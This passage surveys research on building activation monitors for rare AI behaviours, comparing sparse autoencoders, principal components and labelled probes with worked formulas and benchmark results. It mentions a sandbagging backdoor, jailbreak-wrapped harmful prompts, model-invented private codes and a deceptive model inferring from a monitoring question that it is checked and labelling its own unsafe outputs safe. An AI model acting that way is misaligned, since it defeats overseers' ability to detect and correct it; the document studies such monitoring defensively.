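If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 activations, principal components would need about 51 million unlabelled activations, including about 5,100 occurrences of the behaviour, to match a detector built from ten labelled positives. Labels save this much data because they show which activations to average. The formula for the labelled detector doesn't include the frequency p, so ten examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour are as useful as ten of a common one. Someone still has to obtain those examples, and even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.999 can raise far more false alarms than there are real cases when the behaviour is rare.

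### When activations vary unevenly

The calculation assumes equal noise in all directions, but real activations are far from this. In the models Delisle and Tan examined, a single component held most of the variance. Uneven noise makes the search by variance much harder, and more data may not help.

Suppose harmless activity has a variance of 2 along one axis and 1 along another, and the behaviour's direction lies midway between them. With s = 10 and a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the behaviour rotates the principal components by only 0.3 degrees, so both stay about 45 degrees from the behaviour's direction even with unlimited data.

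Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction doesn't solve this. If the rescaling uses data that include the behaviour, it also removes the extra 0.01 of variance, leaving no higher-variance direction for principal component analysis to find. An engineer could calculate the scale from activations known to be harmless, but identifying those is a form of labelling.

Uneven noise also hurts the plain difference vector. If one of the 4,096 directions has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the AUROC from ten positives typically falls from 0.999 to about 0.6, because chance differences along the noisy direction dominate the estimate. Rescaling does work here, because the detector gets the behaviour's direction from the labels and needs the unlabelled data only to measure the noise. It brings the AUROC back to about 0.999.

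*A Sparse PCA Approach to Clustering* (Cai and Zhang, 2016) makes a related point about grouping data without labels. Some methods first discard measurements whose averages are the same in every group. When the noise is correlated, this can increase the error even if the method discards no others, because the discarded measurements could have helped cancel noise in the rest.

### Rare but strong signals

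Variance is a poor way to find a behaviour that is rare but strong. With s = 10 and a frequency of one in a million, the behaviour adds only 0.01% to the variance along its direction. But among ten million activations, about ten would lie more than 6 units out along that direction. Nearly all of these would show the behaviour, because noise alone reaches that far only about once in a billion activations. These extreme values give the distribution a heavier tail than a bell curve with the same variance.

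The limit on principal components sometimes applies to every method. *Sparse PCA* (2024) notes that below this limit, called the BBP threshold, no method can do usefully better if the direction is completely random. That result applies to signals whose strength follows a normal distribution, because the covariance matrix then contains all the available information. A behaviour that is usually absent and occasionally strong leaves evidence that the covariance matrix doesn't capture, and methods that look for sparse causes can use it.

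Finding the direction without labels is still hard in 4,096 dimensions. If two activations x and y both show the behaviour, x·y averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 66. For two harmless activations, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 64. The similarity within a single pair is therefore hard to distinguish from noise, so a method has to combine evidence from many activations that show the behaviour, without knowing which ones they are.

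SAEs can favour rare, strong signals. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest strengths across a batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each activation. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes this as an "activation lottery" in which rare features with large strengths tend to be kept. However, the rare features in its synthetic data were active in 2% of samples, which is very common by the standards of safety monitoring.

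### Why SAEs favour frequent concepts

SAE training minimises an average loss, so a latent that seldom fires has little effect on it. Suppose a concept has strength s and occurs with frequency p. Without a latent, it adds s² to the reconstruction error whenever it occurs. With a latent and a sparsity penalty of λ, the best possible loss is λs − λ²/4, so the average gain from adding the latent is

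p(s − λ/2)²

With λ = 1, a behaviour with strength 10 and a frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives a gain of 0.009. A concept with strength 2 gives the same gain if it occurs 40 times as often. For large s, the gain is close to ps², which is nearly the same quantity that determines whether principal components can find the behaviour. The SAE has room for millions of directions, so it can learn behaviours with much smaller gains than principal components can.

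Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If every concept has the same strength and needs exactly one latent, the best dictionary of a given size contains the most frequent concepts, and a larger one adds rarer concepts in order of frequency.

Some concepts may use up more than one latent. The days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle in activation space, and several latents can represent a circle with lower loss than two can. Suppose a concept is present in a tenth of all activations, and one more latent would reduce its loss by 0.1% of the loss from leaving a concept out entirely. The gain is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, about as much as from a new latent for a concept that occurs once in 10,000 activations. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues,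 a single common concept of this kind took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let the distance from the centre of the circle vary as well, extra latents soon stopped helping.

Rare concepts also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent, the correction to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. If one concept is 1,000 times rarer than another, its direction takes at least 1,000 times as long to improve by the same proportion. Adam, the optimiser used to train most SAEs, adjusts the size of each update, but in a simplified analysis the rarer concept still takes at least √1,000, or about 32, times as long.

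Their remedy divides each update by the latent's expected frequency, after allowing for latents that are active together. They combined this with a slower encoder in which overlapping latents compete to explain an activation, and called the result BeFOND. They tested it on the synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which contain 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the rarest quarter of the features. Matryoshka SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs whose first latents must also work as a smaller dictionary on their own.

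| Method | Standard training | With changes to prevent unused latents |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | not needed |

So poor results on rare features are partly due to the training method. But the rarest features in this benchmark occur about once in 2,000 samples, so each appeared about 100,000 times in training. The scores don't show how well a feature that occurs once in a million samples would be learned. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the improvement was much smaller. BeFOND's best single latent averaged 78.9% accuracy on 113 text classification tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of data.

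*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with a wider range of frequencies, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent.

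Rarity can't be the only explanation, because the same three SAEs recovered almost nothing when every feature was equally common, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Overlap between features also makes recovery harder, increasingly so as more of them are active at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that SAEs generally recover all the true features only when these are extremely sparse. SAEs therefore do better when all concepts are rare, but a concept much rarer than the others is still harder to recover.

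*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proposes giving groups of latents different target frequencies, so that some of them have to specialise in rare features. The method recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in a synthetic test, but those features were equally common, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find a rare feature among frequent ones.

### Concept frequency and dictionary size

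The best-known evidence from a real model comes from Templeton and colleagues (2024), who looked for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in their three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared the results with how often the word for each concept appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The SAEs nearly always had latents for the chemical elements that appeared often, but usually lacked them for the rarest ones. Larger SAEs included rarer concepts.

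A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active latents. The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but 65% of them were inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million active. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents. With 4,096-dimensional activations, such a dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights.

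The largest SAE's coverage was incomplete even for common knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

Templeton and colleagues suggested that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of concepts. A behaviour ten times rarer would then need about ten times as much data, instead of the 100 times needed with principal components.

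Some of the latents that Templeton and colleagues classed as dead could have been detectors for very rare concepts, although many were probably useless. A latent that perfectly detects a concept occurring once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

A concept without its own latent may still be detectable from a combination of other latents. For example, Templeton and colleagues suggest that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. But finding the right combination for a dangerous behaviour usually requires labelled examples.

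### Dictionaries for rare subjects

Instead of using a billion latents, an engineer can make the rare concept more common in the training data, which takes less compute. If the engineer can select text in which a one-in-a-million concept occurs once in 100 activations, the principal-component threshold falls from 410 billion activations to about 4,200.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialised SAEs for particular subjects. For physics, they started with a seed of about 9,200 tokens and searched a large web collection for similar passages, which gave them 13.9 million tokens. They then continued training a general SAE for the small model Gemma-2b on this text. The resulting SAE had latents for many more of the rarer words in physics papers than one trained further on the whole collection.

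They also changed the loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If Lᵢ is the loss on example i, their tilted loss is

(1/t) log(average of e^(tLᵢ))

where a larger t puts more weight on the worst cases. Suppose that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. The rare example has 1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but about 97% of the influence on training when t = 2. In a very small model, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare words at the cost of a slightly higher average error. It emphasises whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which may be unusual formatting as easily as a dangerous behaviour.

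One of their tests was close to a practical use. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Removing gender-related latents raised its accuracy on the worst-affected group to 76.0% with the general SAE and 88.5% with the specialised one. Retraining the classifier afterwards narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 89.0% and 89.5%. The researchers used labelled data to choose how many latents to remove.

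*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) left the general SAE unchanged and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, on the first one's reconstruction errors. In a Qwen model, this raised the explained variance from 45.5% to 72.5% on Russian text and from 57.1% to 71.6% on chemistry text. Results on general text changed by less than 1%. Continuing to train the whole SAE on United Nations debates worked better on the debates than adding a second SAE, but reduced the explained variance on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

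A specialised SAE may still make a worse detector than a direct probe. When Smith and colleagues specialised SAEs for chat data, their SAE probes improved but closed only about half the gap to probes on raw activations. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens for each subject. That much text is easy to collect for Russian, but not for attempted sabotage by a language model.

Specialised dictionaries also lose part of the original advantage, because someone has to know which subject to look for. Muhamed and colleagues suggest deception as a use for their method, but an engineer with ten good examples of deception could train a difference vector instead. A specialised SAE is more useful for discovering related concepts that the examples don't show, or for understanding what a detector responds to.

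### Rare behaviour, common concept

A strong objection to these calculations is that learning a latent depends on how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's training text, which can be much more often than the behaviour occurs in use. A model might deceive its users once in a million conversations, but deception is common in novels, news stories and court reports. If the concept is present in 1 in 1,000 training activations, the threshold for principal components falls from 410 billion to 410,000. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet.

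This helps if the model represents its own deception in much the same way as deception in a story, though the two directions don't have to be identical. If the behaviour shifts activations by 10 and the concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with that shift, the shift along the concept's direction is 3 and the AUROC is 0.98. That is higher than the AUROC from three labelled positives in the earlier calculation. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, the AUROC is 0.76.

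A shared concept can also cause false alarms. Suppose that 1% of harmless activations come from discussions of lying and are shifted by 10 along the concept's direction, while activations from real deception by the model are shifted by 3. The AUROC is still 0.97, but almost every harmless discussion of lying scores higher than almost every real case. A detector trained with labels could learn to distinguish the two if their activations differ in some other direction. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are all different.

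Common concepts can also help detect a dangerous behaviour that is a rare combination of them. For example, Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons detector checks for three subjects, each of which is more common than a request that involves all three. This works for threats that experts can already describe as combinations of familiar concepts.

A dictionary trained on web text is much less likely to learn a behaviour that has no counterpart in human writing. For example, a model might develop a private code during training for passing information to other copies of itself. Web text would contain no examples of that code. Training the dictionary on the model's own activity would provide examples, but only as often as the model used the code.

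## Training a detector from few labelled examples

When a dictionary contains a latent for a behaviour, a detector built on that latent should need fewer labels than a probe trained on the whole activation. Several groups have tested this, mostly on ordinary text classification and sometimes on harmful requests or dishonest answers.

### Fewer weights, more candidates

A probe on a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,096 weights to fit, while an SAE probe with 16 latents has 16. But the engineer also has to use the labels to pick those 16 latents, perhaps from 131,072 candidates. A simple model shows when having fewer weights to fit makes up for having to select the latents.

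In the previous section's example, harmless activations were plentiful and varied equally in every direction, and the behaviour shifted activations by 10. If the shift is only 3, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.98, and the difference vector approaches that limit slowly as the number of labelled examples grows.

| Labelled positives | AUROC of the difference vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 |
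| 30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 300 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

Now suppose that one latent points exactly along the shift. The gap in mean strength that the standard recipe uses to rank latents is about 3 for this one. An irrelevant latent has a gap of zero plus a chance error with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the number of positives. Among m irrelevant latents, the largest chance gap seldom exceeds

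√(2 ln m / n)

With 131,072 latents and ten positives, this limit is 1.5, so the right latent stands out. The detector reaches 0.98, compared with 0.62 for the difference vector from the same ten positives. Dictionary size makes little difference, since a million latents would raise the limit only to 1.7.

The result is weaker if the best latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the shift. Its gap is then 1.5, so ten positives are barely enough to find it, and its AUROC stays at 0.86 even with more labels. The difference vector does better than this latent from about 150 positives.

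SAE probes should therefore do better with few labels and worse with many, and the crossover point depends on how well the latents match the behaviour. They also can't help much when the behaviour is easy to detect. With the earlier shift of 10, for example, the difference vector reached an AUROC of 0.999 with only ten positives.

### 113 tasks with few, uneven or wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage in 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These ranged from easy ones, such as recognising spam, to hard ones, such as telling whether a newspaper had put a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically implies another. The detectors read the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the SAEs came from Gemma Scope.

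The researchers compared SAE probes with five methods that used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- principal component regression with up to 100 components
- nearest neighbours, which gives an activation the label of the training examples most similar to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Logistic regression was most often the best of the five.

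The researchers imitated an engineer who has a toolkit of methods and must choose one before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the procedure. If they had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score for each task, some would have won by luck. Under their procedure, if an SAE probe scored 0.94 in validation and the best other method 0.93, for example, the engineer would switch to the SAE probe, and the switch would count against SAEs if it lowered the test score.

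With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in an activation. In a post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels say they hoped a small set of meaningful latents would make up for the loss when a good probe was hard to train. They tested four conditions of this kind.

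| Condition | Range | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No better than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

The result for scarce data is the most relevant here, and it is stronger than it may look. With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes. The toolkit that included SAE probes therefore mostly used them when examples were scarcest, so the test was close to a direct comparison.

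When Kantamneni and colleagues compared average test scores directly, SAE probes were behind logistic regression in every condition. So the result isn't explained either by the risk that, in a larger toolkit, a worse method gets chosen because it did well in validation by chance. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs, apart from a few tasks where SAE probes did better. Eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 showed only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant.

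Two results in the study suggest that the latents matched the concepts poorly. Probes that used more latents did better on almost every task, often improving smoothly from one latent to several hundred. Probes also did better when they were trained on SAEs with more latents active at once. If one or two latents had captured each concept, adding more would have made little difference.

The shifted data exposed a mismatch between one latent's description and what it detected. In one task, the detector had to recognise texts containing the phrase "living room". A latent described as referring to living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. A latent for laboratory equipment did about as well on the French texts, with an AUROC of 0.65. When the researchers translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the living-room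 latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one, so it detected an English phrase more than the idea of a living room. An engineer reading its description would have had no reason to expect this.

Removing irrelevant latents helped only a little. In three of the shifted tasks, OpenAI's o1 model ranked the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

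These results may reflect the quality of current dictionaries more than the idea of using a few features, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue. On the small model Pythia-70M, a dictionary combined with their slower method of finding sparse combinations was the only unsupervised approach that did better than a probe on raw activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the shortfall on synthetic data with known features, where logistic probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the most frequent features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. However, those probes learned from more than a million labelled activations, so the comparison is weak evidence about performance when labels are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

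### One latent for each concept

A stricter test of a readable detector uses a single latent. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the dictionary should have contained a latent for each.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary responses. The test data also contained harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense. The table gives the average AUROC over two layers in each model.

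| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 |
| Latent with the best AUROC on the training examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| Latent whose description names the concept | 0.695 |
| First principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 |

The two latent detectors differ only in how the researchers chose the latent. Choosing it by description alone gave an AUROC of 0.695, while choosing it with 144 labelled examples gave 0.917. The difference vector, using the same examples, scored higher still. An engineer with labels can therefore choose a much better latent, but may not need one.

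The gap was larger when positive examples were rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples to the test data, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. In one layer of the smaller model, the difference vector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.71, while that of the latent chosen by description fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the descriptions, which were written by language models and often refer to particular words instead of broader ideas. The near tie between the latents and the word counter supports this, since it suggests that vocabulary alone gave away many of the concepts. Deception would be a harder test. The study also used 144 examples per concept, far more than anyone may have of a rare behaviour. But it showed that labels can be cheap when a language model can write the examples. Each example cost less than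 $0.00006, or less than a cent for a concept's whole set.

Single latents did better in a more recent study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compared the best latent with difference vectors, classifiers trained on many latents, and other methods. In Qwen3-14B, the best latent had the highest score for three of five backdoors. For one of these, which made the model sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, the latent scored 0.818 and no alternative scored above 0.774. The results were less consistent in the larger Qwen3-32B, where the best latent scored 0.639 for one backdoor and another method scored 0.806. A single latent can evidently detect some safety-relevant behaviours very well, but it is hard to know in advance which latent will work for which behaviour,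 particularly with only a few examples to choose by.

### When the signal is somewhere in the message

SAE probes perform best when they use activations from every token. A dangerous request may take up one sentence of a long message, and the last token's activation may contain only a weak trace of it. A simple solution is max-pooling, which records each latent's highest activation across the message.

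Max-pooling across tokens suits latents better than raw activations. Suppose the direction (1, 1) represents danger, and a harmless message has two tokens with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Neither has any component along (1, 1), but taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 3), which looks like a strong danger signal. A latent that measures the direction (1, 1) is zero for both tokens, so its maximum is correctly zero.

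Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling in their 2024 detector of prompts about biological weapons. They trained it on synthetic prompts and tested it on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data. Max-pooled latents did slightly better than raw activations on the synthetic prompts and slightly worse on the human-written ones. The largest difference was on prompts in other languages and encodings, including Korean, Hebrew and base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations.

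The weaker result on human-written prompts is a concern, because real users write their own prompts. Bricken and colleagues thought the max-pooled detector might have overfitted the synthetic data, since pooling gave it about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on only the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It did about as well as the classifiers on latents or raw activations. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty weakens the latents, which leaves some of each concept in the unreconstructed part.

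They also suggested a better way to combine tokens, which Kantamneni and colleagues later tried on raw activations. An attention-pooled probe learns two lists of weights, q and v. If hₜ is the activation of token t, the score for a message is

Σ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σ e^(q·hₛ)

and both sums run over all the tokens. The weights v measure the behaviour at each token, and the weights q determine how much each token counts. The probe can therefore learn to concentrate on the relevant sentence without using an SAE.

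This removed much of the SAEs' apparent advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues calculated the share of tasks in which an SAE probe beat the other methods, using a random sample of 60 of their tasks for the pooled versions.

| SAE probe | Best alternative | Share won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Max-pooled or last token | Attention-pooled or last token | 8.7% |

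Attention pooling helped most on tasks where the last token was a poor guide. It raised the raw-activation probe's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81 for hate speech, and from 0.78 to 0.87 for recognising places in Manhattan. Kantamneni and Engels report that promising results for SAEs similarly disappeared throughout their project once they had worked equally hard on the alternative.

An attention-pooled probe has twice as many weights as an ordinary one, and the win rates don't measure how well it does with few positive examples. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, attention probes had a lower AUROC than other probes when negatives far outnumbered positives. Max-pooled latents may still be useful when there are too few labels to learn which tokens matter.

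*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reported a more consistent advantage for SAEs. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues summed each latent's activation over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic classifier on the entire dictionary. They tested this on toxic text in five languages, using different fractions of the training data.

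| Input to the classifier | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All latents, as ones and zeros | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Last token's raw activation | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Latents selected by difference in means | 0.75 to 0.80 |

The SAE classifier kept its lead when training data was limited, but this only weakly supports the idea that a classifier using a few latents needs fewer labels. The best classifier used all 16,000 or more latents, and the one using a small selection came last. In a comparison averaged over transfers between languages, however, small selections did better than the full dictionary and varied less. The only probe on raw activations used the last token, so part of the SAE classifier's lead may have come from reading the whole text.

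Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they converted latents to ones and zeros on their own tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The studies differ in how they pool tokens, which latents they use, how they train the classifier and what they compare it with, so pooling alone can't explain the disagreement.

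Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, also found an advantage for pooled latents. They tested probes on GPT-4o for detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than a raw-activation probe on the last token, and max-pooling the raw activations gave little or no benefit. The exception was sentiment, where the SAE probes did worse with few labels, probably because the last token already summarised the review and the other tokens mostly added noise.

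The paper recommends SAE probes when a monitor must use little compute while running but plenty is available to prepare it. Its own SAE was trained on about 144 billion tokens. The paper didn't test an attention-pooled probe, which would have needed almost as little compute to run and no SAE.

Tillman and Mossing also tested directly whether selecting a small number of latents helps when labels are scarce. If it did, the best number of latents should fall as the training set shrinks. They found that about 1,000 latents was roughly optimal regardless of the amount of training data, although the exact number made little difference. Ten latents were competitive for detecting harassment with the largest training set, so a readable detector was possible in this case, but it did not reduce the number of labels needed.

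### Making more of a few positives

Simpler ways to train a detector with few labels are better supported by evidence. The simplest is to use many more negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this with one to ten positive examples, far fewer than most other studies used.

Adding negatives should work because it reduces the error in the difference vector. If activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, the error in each entry of the vector has a variance of 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. This is 2/n₁ in a balanced set and 1/n₁ with unlimited negatives, the same as in a balanced set with twice as many positives. The previous section's figures for a shift of 10 are for unlimited negatives, and a balanced set lowers them as follows.

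| Positives | Same number of negatives | Unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Tyagi and Heimersheim found gains of a similar size. Their two tasks were detecting spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. For the dishonesty task, they used questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally but wrongly under pressure, so that the probe would learn to recognise dishonesty instead of ignorance.

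| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC over balanced training | Gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |

These are averages for the five probes with the highest AUROC. The extra negatives were less useful for a different kind of spam. On text messages, they raised the AUROC of email detectors trained with one to ten positives by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. A probe can learn from ordinary emails how emails vary, but this may not help it much with text messages.

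Their 13 probe designs included SAE probes, but their conclusions are about the training data and don't recommend SAE probes over the others. Each SAE probe used 1,024 latents, so it wasn't the small, readable detector of the original argument. For spam, the latents came from an SAE with 16,384 latents. An SAE with about 262,000 latents did worse, but it also had fewer latents active on each token, which Kantamneni and colleagues had found to be a disadvantage.

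The researchers also had too few positives to set any aside for tuning, so they fixed the penalty strength and other settings in advance. An engineer with three examples of a dangerous behaviour would be in the same position. Any method that depends on careful tuning, including the choice of an SAE and the number of latents, is at a disadvantage when positives are this scarce.

Another option is to have a language model write more positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini the real spam emails and asked it for new ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.026 and their recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger reduced performance, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar, and the probes seem to have learned GPT-4o mini's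 style.

SAE probes were an exception and kept improving even with 20 times as many positives. Probes that compared an activation with the average positive and negative examples got much worse, possibly because an average includes everything its examples have in common, while the SAE probes could ignore latents for the synthetic style. This result is one of the few signs of an SAE advantage with scarce labels, but it comes from a single task. Synthetic examples are also least trustworthy for poorly understood behaviours, because nobody can check whether the examples are realistic.

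Probes on larger models may also need fewer labels. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, spam probes trained on the same few positive examples tended to do better on larger models, though not with every increase in size.

A description of the behaviour can also replace some of the labels. In prompted probing, the monitor adds a question after the message, such as whether it contains violence, and applies a probe to the last token of the extended text. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token, so the probe has less to learn. Tillman and Mossing found that this method made the most efficient use of labels overall, and that its advantage over an ordinary last-token probe was largest when labels were scarcest. Combining it with SAE latents brought little further improvement.

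Asking the model the question directly requires no labels and was a strong alternative when few were available. *SAE-Audit* (2026) found something similar when predicting whether clinical trials would be completed. With 750 labelled trials, an SAE probe was 59.1% accurate, compared with 61.0% for a language model alone. Giving the language model evidence from the probe raised its accuracy to 63.6%.

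Prompted probing takes more compute because the model has to process the message again. But if the question comes after the message, the monitor can process the message once and reuse the result for any number of questions. Tillman and Mossing see a more serious risk when the monitored model is also the monitor. A deceptive model could infer from the question that it is being checked, and might then label its own unsafe outputs as safe. A probe that uses only the activations from the original answer gives the model no such cue, whether or not the probe uses an SAE.

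## Detecting the same behaviour in new kinds of data

A monitor usually runs on data that differ from its training examples. Users write in styles that the training data lack, and a model may deceive people in situations that no experiment covered. The case for dictionaries rests partly on the premise that a probe on a few latents will generalise to such data better than a probe on the whole activation.

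### Noise, spurious correlation and true signal

Smith and colleagues tested this premise on harmful requests. They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a detector can learn. Noise is specific to the training examples and fails on new ones, even from the same source. A spurious correlation holds for new examples from the same source but not for those from other sources. The true signal predicts the behaviour in new examples from either kind of source.

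More training data reduces noise but does not remove spurious correlations. Suppose harmful and harmless training prompts differ on average by 2 along a direction for harmful intent and by 3 along a direction for formatting, with a variance of 1 along each. The difference vector is (2, 3), and extra examples from the same source only bring the estimate closer to it. The table gives the AUROC of this vector and of two detectors that each use a single, perfectly accurate latent.

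| Detector | Same source | New source, formatting doesn't differ | New source, formatting difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.995 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Latent for harmful intent | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Latent for formatting | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The latent for harmful intent is the best detector on new sources, but the standard recipe would select the latent for formatting, because it has the larger gap between the classes in the training data. Even a perfect dictionary helps only if the true signal has the larger gap there, or if someone recognises the formatting latent and removes it. A test on held-out prompts from the same source wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the formatting latent scores 0.98 on them.

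### Harmful requests in new wording

Smith and colleagues built their training data from harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test of whether models refuse, and harmless instructions in Alpaca, a collection for training chat models. They added jailbreaks, mostly role-play scenarios, to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. A request kept its harmful label even if the jailbreak succeeded, so the detector had to recognise what the user wanted.

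The training set had 4,046 prompts and the shifted test set had 3,850. The shifted prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that sound toxic. They also used two jailbreaks and two harmless tasks that did not appear in the training data.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but was clearly worse than the raw probe on the shifted prompts. The researchers had expected the opposite. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result on their shifted tasks.

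Finetuning the SAEs on the model's chats closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the raw probe. Several variations made no clear difference, including training new SAEs from scratch on chats, replacing some of the latents, and adding the harmful prompts to the SAEs' training data.

They suggest four possible reasons for the SAE probes' poor results.

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary.
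2. It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned those concepts imprecisely.
3. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them with other latents.
4. The dictionary may represent spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal, so limiting the probe to a few latents doesn't favour the true signal.

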